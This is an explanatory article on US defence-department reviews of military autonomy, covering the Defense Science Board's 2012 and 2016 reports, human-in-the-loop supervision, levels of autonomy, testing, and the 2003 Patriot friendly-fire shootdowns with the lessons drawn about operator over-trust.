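# Defence-department reviews of military autonomy: human control, testing and certification

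## The reviews, their authors and the terms they use

In military usage, autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a function by itself within limits set by its designers and commanders. Armed forces have used limited forms of it for decades, such as autopilots and homing missiles. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then led the US to acquire large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and bomb-disposal robots, most of which still needed a person at the controls. Around 2010, the US defence department began asking expert panels how much more of this work machines could do by themselves and what the obstacles were. The panels published their main reports between 2012 and 2024. Advisers to the British, French and Dutch governments have studied parts of the same question.

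### What the department asked

The first request went out on 29 March 2010, from the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics, then the department's chief weapons buyer, to the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), includes the text. The under secretary wanted a task force to find missed opportunities in the services' plans, look for "more aggressive application" of autonomy, and identify the barriers to it. The letter listed "failures of imagination" and the habit of applying ideas from crewed vehicles to uncrewed ones among those barriers. The task force was also to consider testing needs and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and to produce a roadmap for reaching the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as fast as possible.

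In November 2014 the under secretary made a second request, asking which scientific, engineering and policy problems the department had to solve before it could use autonomy more widely "across all warfighting domains". This led to the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016).

Both requests were based on the assumption that the forces should use more autonomy. The experts could say where, how fast and what to repair first, but nobody had asked them whether to hold back, so the Board's call for the department to accelerate partly reflects the request it was given. One result, which Micah Zenko noted in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the 2016 study discusses fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use but makes no specific recommendation about them.

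The 2012 task force blamed the department at least as much as the technology for the obstacles to autonomy. It found that automated take-off and landing, navigation between set points and route planning already worked, but that the services used them unevenly. It also found that designs were poor, the services did not coordinate their research, and commanders had rushed systems to war before anyone had worked out how to use them or train for them. Operators doubted that the machines would do what they were supposed to do. The second study, from 2016, treats trust as the core issue for any wider use.

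### The Board, and what its advice is worth

The department set up the Defense Science Board in 1956 in response to the Hoover Commission, a review of how the federal government was organised, according to the Board's *History of the DSB*. When the Department of Defense (2024) renewed the Board's charter that May, it capped the Board at 40 members, all of them "eminent authorities" in science, technology, manufacturing, procurement or related matters. Members serve for one to four years, are paid only expenses, and work on specific tasks set by the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. Each is supposed to give their own best judgment, free from conflicts of interest.

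Task forces do the detailed work, and some of the people who know uncrewed systems best work for the companies that sell them. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the 2012 task force. Of its ten other members, four came from universities and three from the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The rest were two retired senior officers, one of them at the Air Force Academy, and an official from DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. The task force put poor design first on its list of obstacles, an unflattering finding for the manufacturers.

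None of this advice is binding, and the Board's reports open with a notice that their contents do not necessarily represent the department's official position. A directive is an order from the secretary or deputy secretary that every part of the department must follow. The most important one for this subject is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. A military standard sets technical requirements for a design or a test, and a contractor must meet them when the contract cites the standard. Doctrine is the agreed teaching on how forces should fight, which commanders follow with room for judgment. The Board's recommendations take effect only when an official writes them into a directive, standard or doctrine, or funds them.

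The Board no longer exists. On 29 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a younger panel that had drawn members from technology and finance (War Department, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) gave the combined Science, Technology, and Innovation Board the missions of both, and the old boards were to close once it was established. The new board has no more authority than they had, since under its February 2026 *Charter* the under secretary for research and engineering "may act" on its recommendations.

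Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) lists autonomy and testing among the new members' fields. Their first tasks, according to Edwards (2026) in *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*, are on other subjects: a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and faster delivery of software.

Since 2025 the US defence department has also called itself the Department of War, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board* describes as a rebranding by the Trump administration. Officials use both names, sometimes on the same page. For example, the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) uses the old name in its heading and the new one in its text.

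### The main reviews by date

- July 2012: the Defense Science Board's first task force on autonomy, with evidence gathered to October 2011, explained why the services made too little use of autonomy that already worked.
- 2015 and 2019: *Autonomous Horizons*, two volumes from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist (and so in-house advice), covered teamwork between people and machines and then how to build the machines.
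- June 2016: the Defense Science Board's summer study, with evidence gathered to August 2015, looked for ways to build justified trust and proposed ten trial projects.
- 2019: the Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for military AI, which the department adopted in 2020.
- 2023: the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported on how the Air Force should test systems that contain AI.
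- August 2024: the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study that Congress had requested, covered the department's testing as a whole, with AI as one of three emerging technologies that strain it.

The Board also wrote on related subjects. *Defense Science Board*, a Federation of American Scientists list of selected reports, includes *Countering Autonomy* from September 2020.

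The reviews' dates matter because the technology changed during the years in which they were written. Today's machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following a programmer's rules, spread rapidly after a deep neural network (a many-layered program of this kind) won a prominent image-recognition contest in autumn 2012. The first task force had stopped taking evidence a year earlier. It listed learning among the technologies that needed more research, but it wrote before the methods that now dominate the field had been shown to work well.

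The 2016 study is a borderline case. Its members knew of deep neural networks and warned that such a program's "reasoning" might be very different from a person's. They also worried that machines that keep learning in service might no longer behave as they did when tested. Yet their table of forecasts lists natural-language processing as "likely available near term", and abstraction and the transfer of skills between tasks as long term. Large language models have since made much of that table out of date. Both volumes of *Autonomous Horizons* and the ethical principles also came out before those models reached the general public in late 2022, and only the reports of 2023 and 2024 came out afterwards. The 2012 report contains plenty of advice about overloaded operators and hurried purchasing, which will probably stay useful for longer than a technology forecast.

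### Autonomy and automation

A surveillance drone that loses its radio link to its pilot can wait for a set time, then turn round, fly a stored route back to base and land. No one steers it, but people decided beforehand how long it should wait, which route it should take and where home is. The 2012 task force counted this automatic return among the proven capabilities that the services used too little. It fits the task force's definition of autonomy, which covers any capability that lets an action of a system be "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". In the task force's view, software always has limits that someone designed, and a human operator supervises every autonomous system at some level.

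The Board changed its definition four years later, in its 2016 study. The study classes a system that follows fixed rules with no room for deviation as automated rather than autonomous. To be autonomous, a system must put together different courses of action and choose among them, using information about its goals, its surroundings and its own condition. The drone with the stored route is therefore only automated. A drone that lost its link, checked its fuel, detected a storm across the usual way home and worked out a detour would count as autonomous.

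So the same aircraft can be autonomous in one report and automated in the other, which matters when comparing their recommendations. The broader definition is more useful for questions of control and safety, because an aircraft following a fixed rule can also go to the wrong place. Even under the stricter definition, the Board conceded that no machine or person is fully autonomous, so it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

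The 2016 study also covers software that plans or advises, such as a program that drafts a schedule of air missions. It calls this "autonomy at rest" and uses "autonomy in motion" for robots and vehicles.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, because they are busy or the link is down, the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

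The 2012 task force noted that a single system may need a human in the loop for some functions while running others alone. For example, a drone might hold its own course and height while its crew approves every change of search area.

The Board's 2016 study uses "on the loop" more broadly than most people, who mean someone who watches the machine and can stop it. In the study's diagram, the person in the loop confirms ordinary actions and refuses any that fall outside the machine's design limits. The person on the loop can also step in when needed to permit actions outside those limits, so that the team can seize an opportunity the designers had not foreseen.

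A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its makers designed it to work and have shown that it does. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well the system performs in the current situation, with less reliance near the edge of the envelope and none outside it.

### The kinds of testing

Engineers verify a finished system by checking that it meets its written requirements, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. The Defense Science Board explained the two terms in 2024 with a V-shaped diagram. Engineers work down the left side, turning an idea of how the forces will use the system into requirements and then into a detailed design, and planning the checks as they go. They work up the right side, assembling the parts and verifying them against those requirements, from single devices to the complete system. At the top, they validate the complete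 system after it has passed verification.

The returning drone could pass verification and still fail validation. Its specification might require it to start for home within thirty seconds of losing its link and to land within ten metres of its takeoff point. Engineers could cut the link, time the turn, measure the landing and record a pass. But if a navy crew then launched the drone from a moving ship, it would return to the takeoff point and land in the sea, because whoever wrote the requirement assumed it would take off from an airfield.

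The US system uses developmental testing mainly for verification and operational testing for validation. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while a system is still in development and compare the system and its components with the specification. US law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic operational conditions". Its purpose is to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat when used by "typical military users". Testing with typical users matters because a system that works for the engineers who built it may be too difficult for a tired crew with a few weeks' training.

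The armed services run most of these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' operational tests and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge the results.

The office that oversees the services' testing has less capacity than when the Board wrote its reports. Defense One reported in February 2026 that the department had cut it by about half in May 2025. A former senior defence official told the outlet that the cut was not a problem in itself, because the services do the initial testing and have the stronger motive to keep unsafe software away from their own people. That may be true, but the services also want the equipment, and Congress set up a separate office for that reason.

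## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Around 2010, US military planners often used a single number, a system's "level of autonomy", to settle how to divide decisions between a person and a computer. A higher level meant that the machine did more by itself. The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force wanted the Defense Department to abandon these levels and divide the work one decision at a time.

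### What a scale of levels looks like

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worked it out with William Verplank in the 1970s. Its ten levels describe ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. For a drone that must choose its next search area, they would run roughly like this:

1. The crew chooses the area without help from the computer.
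2. The computer lists all the possible areas.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one area.
5. The computer recommends one area and sends the drone there if the crew approves.
6. The computer gives the crew a limited time to object, then sends the drone.
7. The computer sends the drone and then tells the crew.
8. The computer sends the drone and tells the crew only if they ask.
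9. The computer sends the drone and tells the crew only if its program rates the news as worth passing on.
10. The computer chooses and acts without regard to the crew.

Up to level 5 the crew is in the loop, and at level 6 it is on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the crew learns of the computer's choice only after the computer has acted on it, if at all.

According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. Others then turned them into a development plan, in which engineers build a machine at one level and work towards the next. The task force found that the services, and even separate groups within one service, spent a lot of time and money on such definitions and plans.

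### Why the Board rejected levels

A drone operates at two levels at once if it holds its own course (level 7 or above) while its crew interprets the camera images unaided (level 1). The division of work also changes during a flight. A crew may let the software fly over empty desert, then take back the controls over a crowded town. The Defense Science Board therefore considered it a mistake to design a class of vehicles to operate at one level for a whole mission.

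The task force also criticised the scale's effect on design. A level describes the computer, so a programme that must reach a certain level will spend its money on the computer's functions. It may neglect the displays that show a crew what the machine is doing and whether it is still pursuing the mission's aim, and crews do not trust a machine they cannot follow. The task force blamed levels for brittle designs, which work well in the conditions their designers expected but fail abruptly in others. The services then had to add staff to compensate.

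The review also argued that treating autonomy as a series of levels made commanders more afraid of it. It reported signs that people saw only two options, full autonomy or full remote control, and so overlooked modest aids, such as software that stops a robot from hitting a wall while a soldier steers.

Anyone can check the argument about functions by listing what a drone does and seeing that a single level does not fit every function. The evidence that levels caused bad designs is weaker. The Board's task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not, and it also blamed the same faults on the rush to get systems to war.

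The Board made a strong case against giving a whole vehicle a single level, but its argument is much weaker against rating each function separately. In 2000 Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, published a version of the scale that rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

### The three views

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a "reference framework" in which designers examine a system from three perspectives. It offered the framework as a candidate for the department to refine.

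One view sorts decisions by echelon, or rank in the chain of command. The operator of a vehicle and its sensors steers, points the camera, manages the radio link and monitors the vehicle's condition. The section leader plans the mission, changes the plan when necessary and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander works out what is happening across the whole area, chooses among broader plans and prepares for things to go wrong. Designers list the functions at each rank and decide whether a person, the computer or both should perform each one. The task force found that most existing automation served the operator. Commanders' staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets largely by hand, although computers are good at this kind of calculation.

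The division can also be considered by mission phase. At the start, software can plan a route, prepare alternatives and take off, and people can limit what it may decide later. During the main part of the mission, it can fly between set points and check whether the plan still makes sense. At the end, it can sort the data, fly home and land. Most of the effort had gone into the main part of missions that went to plan. Looking at each phase separately shows designers what they have left out at the start and end, and what the system will do when something changes.

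The last view deals with the side effects of autonomy. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon that can expand what a system does, and listed five trade-offs that can burst it if designers ignore them.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises | More precise results in situations that designers understand | A more brittle system |
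| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Sensible use of computing power | The system sticks to a wrong plan or has difficulty revising it |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Action at the right rank | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | A close view against a wide one | A suitable balance between area and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | More trust, because the handling of risk suits the mission's goals | Cooperation breaks down |

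(The report's introductory list has the descriptions of impact and perspectives the wrong way round, but its table and the discussion after it have them right.)

The Board illustrates fitness with the growth of drone patrols. Planners had expected to keep 20 "orbits" going, each a patrol that aircraft take turns to fly, but commanders came to want 85, day and night. This was more than the designers had allowed for, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol.

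One trade-off concerns plans. A program that assumes the world still matches its plan saves computing power, but it can fail to detect that the world has changed. Another trade-off concerns impact. On a stealth mission, for example, a drone may need to make more decisions on board, which makes it harder for its commanders to keep track of what it is doing. Commanders who distrust the drone leave it unused, while those who trust it too much are surprised by what it does.

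The task force illustrated the remaining two trade-offs with the Predator, the propeller-driven drone that the Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. In its example of a failure of perspectives, the Predator collected so much data that the number of analysts needed to sort through it rose by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The example for responsibility is takeoff and landing, which people still handled. The task force wrote that 30% of the aircraft's operating costs "could be reduced" if the machine did both, but it did not make clear how much of that 30% the Air Force would save. It gave no source for any of these figures, so they are best read as rough indications. Even so, the Predator had too little automation for takeoff and landing and collected more data than its people could use, and a single level of autonomy would have hidden both problems.

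The five trade-offs give designers good questions to ask but no way to score the answers. The task force said that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness, and it did not have one.

### A reconnaissance drone, function by function

Suppose that an army unit sends a drone to watch a valley road for a convoy of stolen fuel trucks. The unit could divide the work by phase and rank like this:

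| Phase | Operator | Section leader | Mission commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Software takes off; the operator can abort | Software drafts a route and a plan for a lost radio link; the leader corrects and approves them | The commander sets the search area and the changes that software may make by itself |
| Search | Software flies the route and marks possible trucks in the video; the operator decides which are fuel trucks | Software proposes a detour round bad weather; the leader approves it, or the drone takes it unasked if the link is down | The commander judges what the traffic means and whether to move the drone |
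| Return | Software flies home and lands; the operator can abort | Software sorts the video; the leader decides what analysts should see first | The commander decides whether to send another drone |

On Sheridan's scale, the take-off is at about level 6, the approved route at level 5 and the commander's choice of search area at level 1. Halfway through the search, the drone steers itself at level 7, the software narrows down the trucks for the operator at level 3, and the commander interprets the traffic at level 1. If the radio link fails, the detour moves from level 5 to level 7 or higher without any change of settings, because nobody can approve it.

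The six levels in normal operation average about 4, but that average describes none of these functions. A rival manufacturer might offer a drone with the same average that identifies the fuel trucks by itself but needs a pilot to land it. The unit would have to keep a trained pilot at the airfield, and the drone might follow the wrong trucks for an hour before anyone noticed. The table also helps to find problems that arise when one function affects another. If the software marks every milk tanker in the valley, the operator will fall behind. If the section leader approves a detour while the operator is following a truck, the operator may lose it.

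The framework does not determine which decisions a person must keep, so a designer could assign every decision to the software and still follow it. The 2012 task force did set one limit in its chapter on procurement, where it described keeping a human in the loop as essential for critical decisions such as releasing weapons. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study divided roles over a system's whole life. People would do most of the initial design, including setting limits on the machine's behaviour, and could share later development with machines that learn. In service, the division of work might shift during a mission, but only people could change the mission's parameters or its rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may attack.

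### The substitution myth

Much of the interest in autonomy came from the hope of needing fewer staff. By the time the Defense Science Board's first task force wrote its report, the Air Force had said that staffing its uncrewed aircraft was its most critical personnel problem. Even a small drone that soldiers launched themselves often needed two people, one to fly it and one to watch the video. The task force thought existing software could let one part-time operator handle several drones.

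It nevertheless warned against the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. A new machine changes how people work, what they are responsible for and what training they need. If software lands the drone, the crew gets less practice at landing, but someone must still be able to land it when the software cannot, and someone must maintain the software. The task force had seen the services use systems in ways their designers had not foreseen and then add people to work around the systems' limitations.

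Counting only pilots leaves out many of the people needed to operate drones. About a third of the people who supported the Air Force's drones processed and interpreted data, which would be more than 50 people in a patrol staffed by 170. A better autopilot would not replace any of them, and it would give them more work if commanders used the saving in pilots to fly more aircraft.

The Board's task force called some advocates' comparison of future drone operators to air traffic controllers, who handle many aircraft at once, a fallacy. When a crewed aircraft is in difficulty, the pilot on board handles it and the controller never takes over the controls, but a drone's operator must suddenly become its pilot. DARPA had shown one person controlling four combat drones, but only while everything worked normally. People are slow to take over from a machine they have not been following, so the demonstration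 gives little indication of how many drones one person could manage in a crisis.

The task force promoted autonomy partly as a way to save staff, although it warned that earlier systems had needed more people than promised. It expected that one person would be able to manage several aircraft, that on-board monitoring would reduce maintenance staff, and that software would let each analyst handle more data. The warning and the expected savings are compatible as long as someone counts the whole staff before and after a change, but the task force gave no such totals for its own proposals.

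### Do people supervise every autonomous system?

In a 2012 report, the Defense Science Board said that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This was meant to reassure, because its task force thought that images of computers acting out of control were putting some military leaders off useful technology. The task force added that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a short Federation of American Scientists note on the report, repeated the claim about supervision and joked that the Board was not asking for Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

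To show that every system is supervised, someone would have to define supervision, list the systems in use and check each one. The task force instead relied on its definition of autonomy. Designers always set the limits of the software, so if setting limits counts as supervision, every system is supervised. Even a naval mine would count as supervised, because people chose what sets it off and where to lay it, although nobody is watching when a ship passes.

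Some of the report's own examples stretch the word almost as far. It describes "taskable agents", machines that receive "sole responsibility for the mission" while the people who sent them attend to other work. On a secret surveillance mission, such a machine might work independently for days or weeks. People would give it orders and read its results, but for most of that time perhaps nobody could stop it. In a passage on satellites, the report refers to degrees of autonomy from "limited to full". Directive 3000.09, issued four months later, defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to choose and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

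In 2016 the Defense Science Board argued that all acts of war must follow policy, and so "in some sense, there is no completely autonomous behavior". This argument concerns what forces are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. For example, a soldier on patrol must follow policy but can break it when no officer is watching.

The 2016 study also cites "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'", a 2013 essay by Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods. They criticise the term "autonomy" and point out that it covers two different things: how well a machine can manage by itself, and how free it is from outside control. A crude drone with a broken radio is free from control but can manage very little by itself. A sophisticated drone may be able to manage a great deal by itself yet have no freedom because its crew approves every move. The Board is right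 that no machine can manage by itself in all conditions, but that does not mean someone is in control of it.

A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from June calls for designs that let operators detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. Such a legal requirement would be unnecessary if every system already gave operators this kind of control.

The Board's claim is more useful as a statement about responsibility. The first task force complained that many companies and programme managers seemed to think the ordinary duties of people who design and use machines did not apply to autonomy. It makes sense to remind them that a person is always answerable for what a system does. "Supervised" is a poor word for this responsibility because it suggests that someone is watching the system.

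### Why levels survived

Levels of autonomy are easier to specify and test than an instruction to balance efficiency against thoroughness. For example, an officer can write a contract for route planning at level 5, and a tester can check whether the software waits for approval.

Rules need categories even more, because officials must be able to tell whether a rule applies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the text of Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not autonomous systems in cyberspace. The Board's main objection does not apply to these two categories, because they concern a single function, choosing and attacking targets. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator selects every target.

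The directive also addresses the human-machine team that the Board cared about. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, as well as controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand.

Public debate also needs short labels. Drivers can learn from the car industry's 0-to-5 scale whether they are supposed to watch the road, though the number leaves out most of what the car does. The U.S. Senate bill uses the heading "levels of human judgment", which describes the person's part in a decision rather than the machine's.

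The Defense Science Board told the department in its briefing slides to "abandon efforts to define" levels of autonomy, but talk of levels continued. In April 2014 an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the task force's report called the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, a waypoint "on the road to fully autonomous systems". In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) presented the work of the department's autonomy researchers, whose group he led. He listed the three views and repeated that neither fighter nor machine is truly autonomous. In the same slides he promised "greater levels of autonomous behavior" and gave evidence from tests of "a fully autonomous system" as a long-term aim. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the Navy, was still writing about "higher levels of autonomy" and treating the meaning of "autonomy" as unsettled.

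Some of this is ordinary English, in which "a higher level" just means "more", and none of it proves that engineers were still designing vehicles to a numbered level. But the Board had wanted its framework to become standard across all the department's programmes, and ten years later people were still proposing new ones. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power think tank, proposed one for uncrewed aircraft, with separate views for the people who fight with them and the engineers who build them.

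## Why supervising automated weapons is hard, and what the reviews proposed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though people were supervising the missiles. The Patriot is a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies it, and the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

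John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and, after 2003, led the Army's efforts to make its crews more vigilant.

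### The Patriot incidents in order

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol then appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, and received no reply.

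The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator both died (Ministry of Defence, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*, 2003). The computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its descent towards the base matched that type of missile's flight profile. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

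Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The US Army reported no deaths or injuries.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

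On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it turned on its own seeker and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the jet was on a bombing run near Karbala and identified the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30.

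According to the British account of the first shootdown, people approved a machine's mistake. Hawley writes that in the second, an officer set off an attack unintentionally because he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

### What the investigators concluded

US Central Command, which ran the war, said the Tornado was lost because its IFF equipment failed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

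The British inquiry agreed that the IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning, but it listed seven other contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the types Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

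A Defense Science Board (2005) task force examined the Patriot's overall performance in the war. Its findings were mostly favourable. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none had caused damage or loss of life. The task force also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system had worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war being fought.

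Hawley counted only 11 Patriot engagements in that war, and two of them, almost one in five, were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amounted to one in 20,500. There were more than 4,000 sorties for each enemy missile, so even a very rare error would account for a large share of the shots. A crew could watch the system track friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and conclude that it was reliable, but they needed to know how far to believe it on the rare occasions when it reported an enemy.

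The Board's task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agreed that the crews had relied too much on automation, but he doubted that giving people more authority would help much if they lacked the expertise to use it.

Hawley traced the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. The Patriot's engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little chance of meeting a friendly aircraft. The Patriot worked lower down, in crowded skies. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to manage every step. The Patriot's apparent success then led to complacency, Hawley wrote, and the Army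 reduced its crews' experience and training.

A July 2003 Army briefing supports part of this account. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years it had trained the officers who control Patriot fire mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied".

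Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a personal reason to see the shootdowns as proof he was right. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, noting that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes. But the Board, the British inquiry and Hawley all found that training had taught crews to trust the system, and the Army's own inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills".

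That inquiry also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew believed it was shooting at a ballistic missile and had done what the Army trained it to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

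The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave people firm control, but Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. In his view, the order took the Patriot out of combat. Luckily for the Army, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot had to stop.

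### Why people are slow to take over

Anyone who takes over from a failing machine must notice that something is wrong and then work out what it is. Slides published by NASA use this distinction to explain accidents in aviation and elsewhere. People who trust a reliable system stop checking it, so they miss the first signs of trouble. When they do notice, they have not been following events closely enough to understand them.

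Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The phrase refers to operators' knowledge rather than their authority, so an operator can have the problem while being "on the loop" in the military sense. Its opposite is situation awareness, which means seeing what is happening, understanding what it means and being able to predict what will happen next.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the first volume of the study by its chief scientist's office, gives three reasons why automation lowers situation awareness:

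- Displays often leave out information that operators need and give little feedback about what the system is doing.
- Monitoring is a task people do badly, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes.
- People absorb less when they passively watch a process than when they carry it out.

Officers who track aircraft by hand have to think about where each one came from and where it is going. When a computer does the tracking, they can watch the same screen for an hour and remember much less, so telling them to pay attention has limited value. Major General Michael Vane, whose questions led to Hawley's investigation, described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

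Airline pilots have had similar trouble with cockpit automation, even though they are highly trained and their own lives are at stake. Zacharias collected several cases in *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2016 slide briefing with the same title as the Air Force study. In one, a DC-10 landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and halfway down the runway. The automatic throttle was probably faulty, and the crew, apparently not watching the airspeed, never noticed. In another, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "3.3". The computer was in a different mode, in which the entry meant 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed. The tactical director's order to bring the launchers to ready was a similar mistake, because its effect depended on a mode that he did not have in mind.

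Greg Zacharias, who was then the Air Force's chief scientist, also used some simple arithmetic to show why adding a person may not make a system more reliable. Suppose that a person judges correctly 90% of the time and a machine 85% of the time. If they work independently, and the team succeeds whenever at least one of them is right, it fails only when both are wrong:

1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985

This is a success rate of about 98%. But if the person sees only what the machine passes on, both have to be right:

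0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The team then succeeds only about 77% of the time, less often than either would alone.

The first figure is optimistic, since it assumes that when the two disagree, someone can tell which is right. The second is closer to the position of the Tornado's attackers. They had a person's judgment, but almost everything that person knew came from the computer that had made the mistake. A working link to headquarters would have given them a second source of information, and the British inquiry thought this would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

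### Why better automation can make supervision worse

Mica Endsley, who was the Air Force's chief scientist when it published *Autonomous Horizons* and signed the study's foreword, has argued that making a machine more reliable can make it harder to supervise. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) described an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less able to take over when they must, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), an article about her work, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes and notes that all three get worse as the automation gets better.

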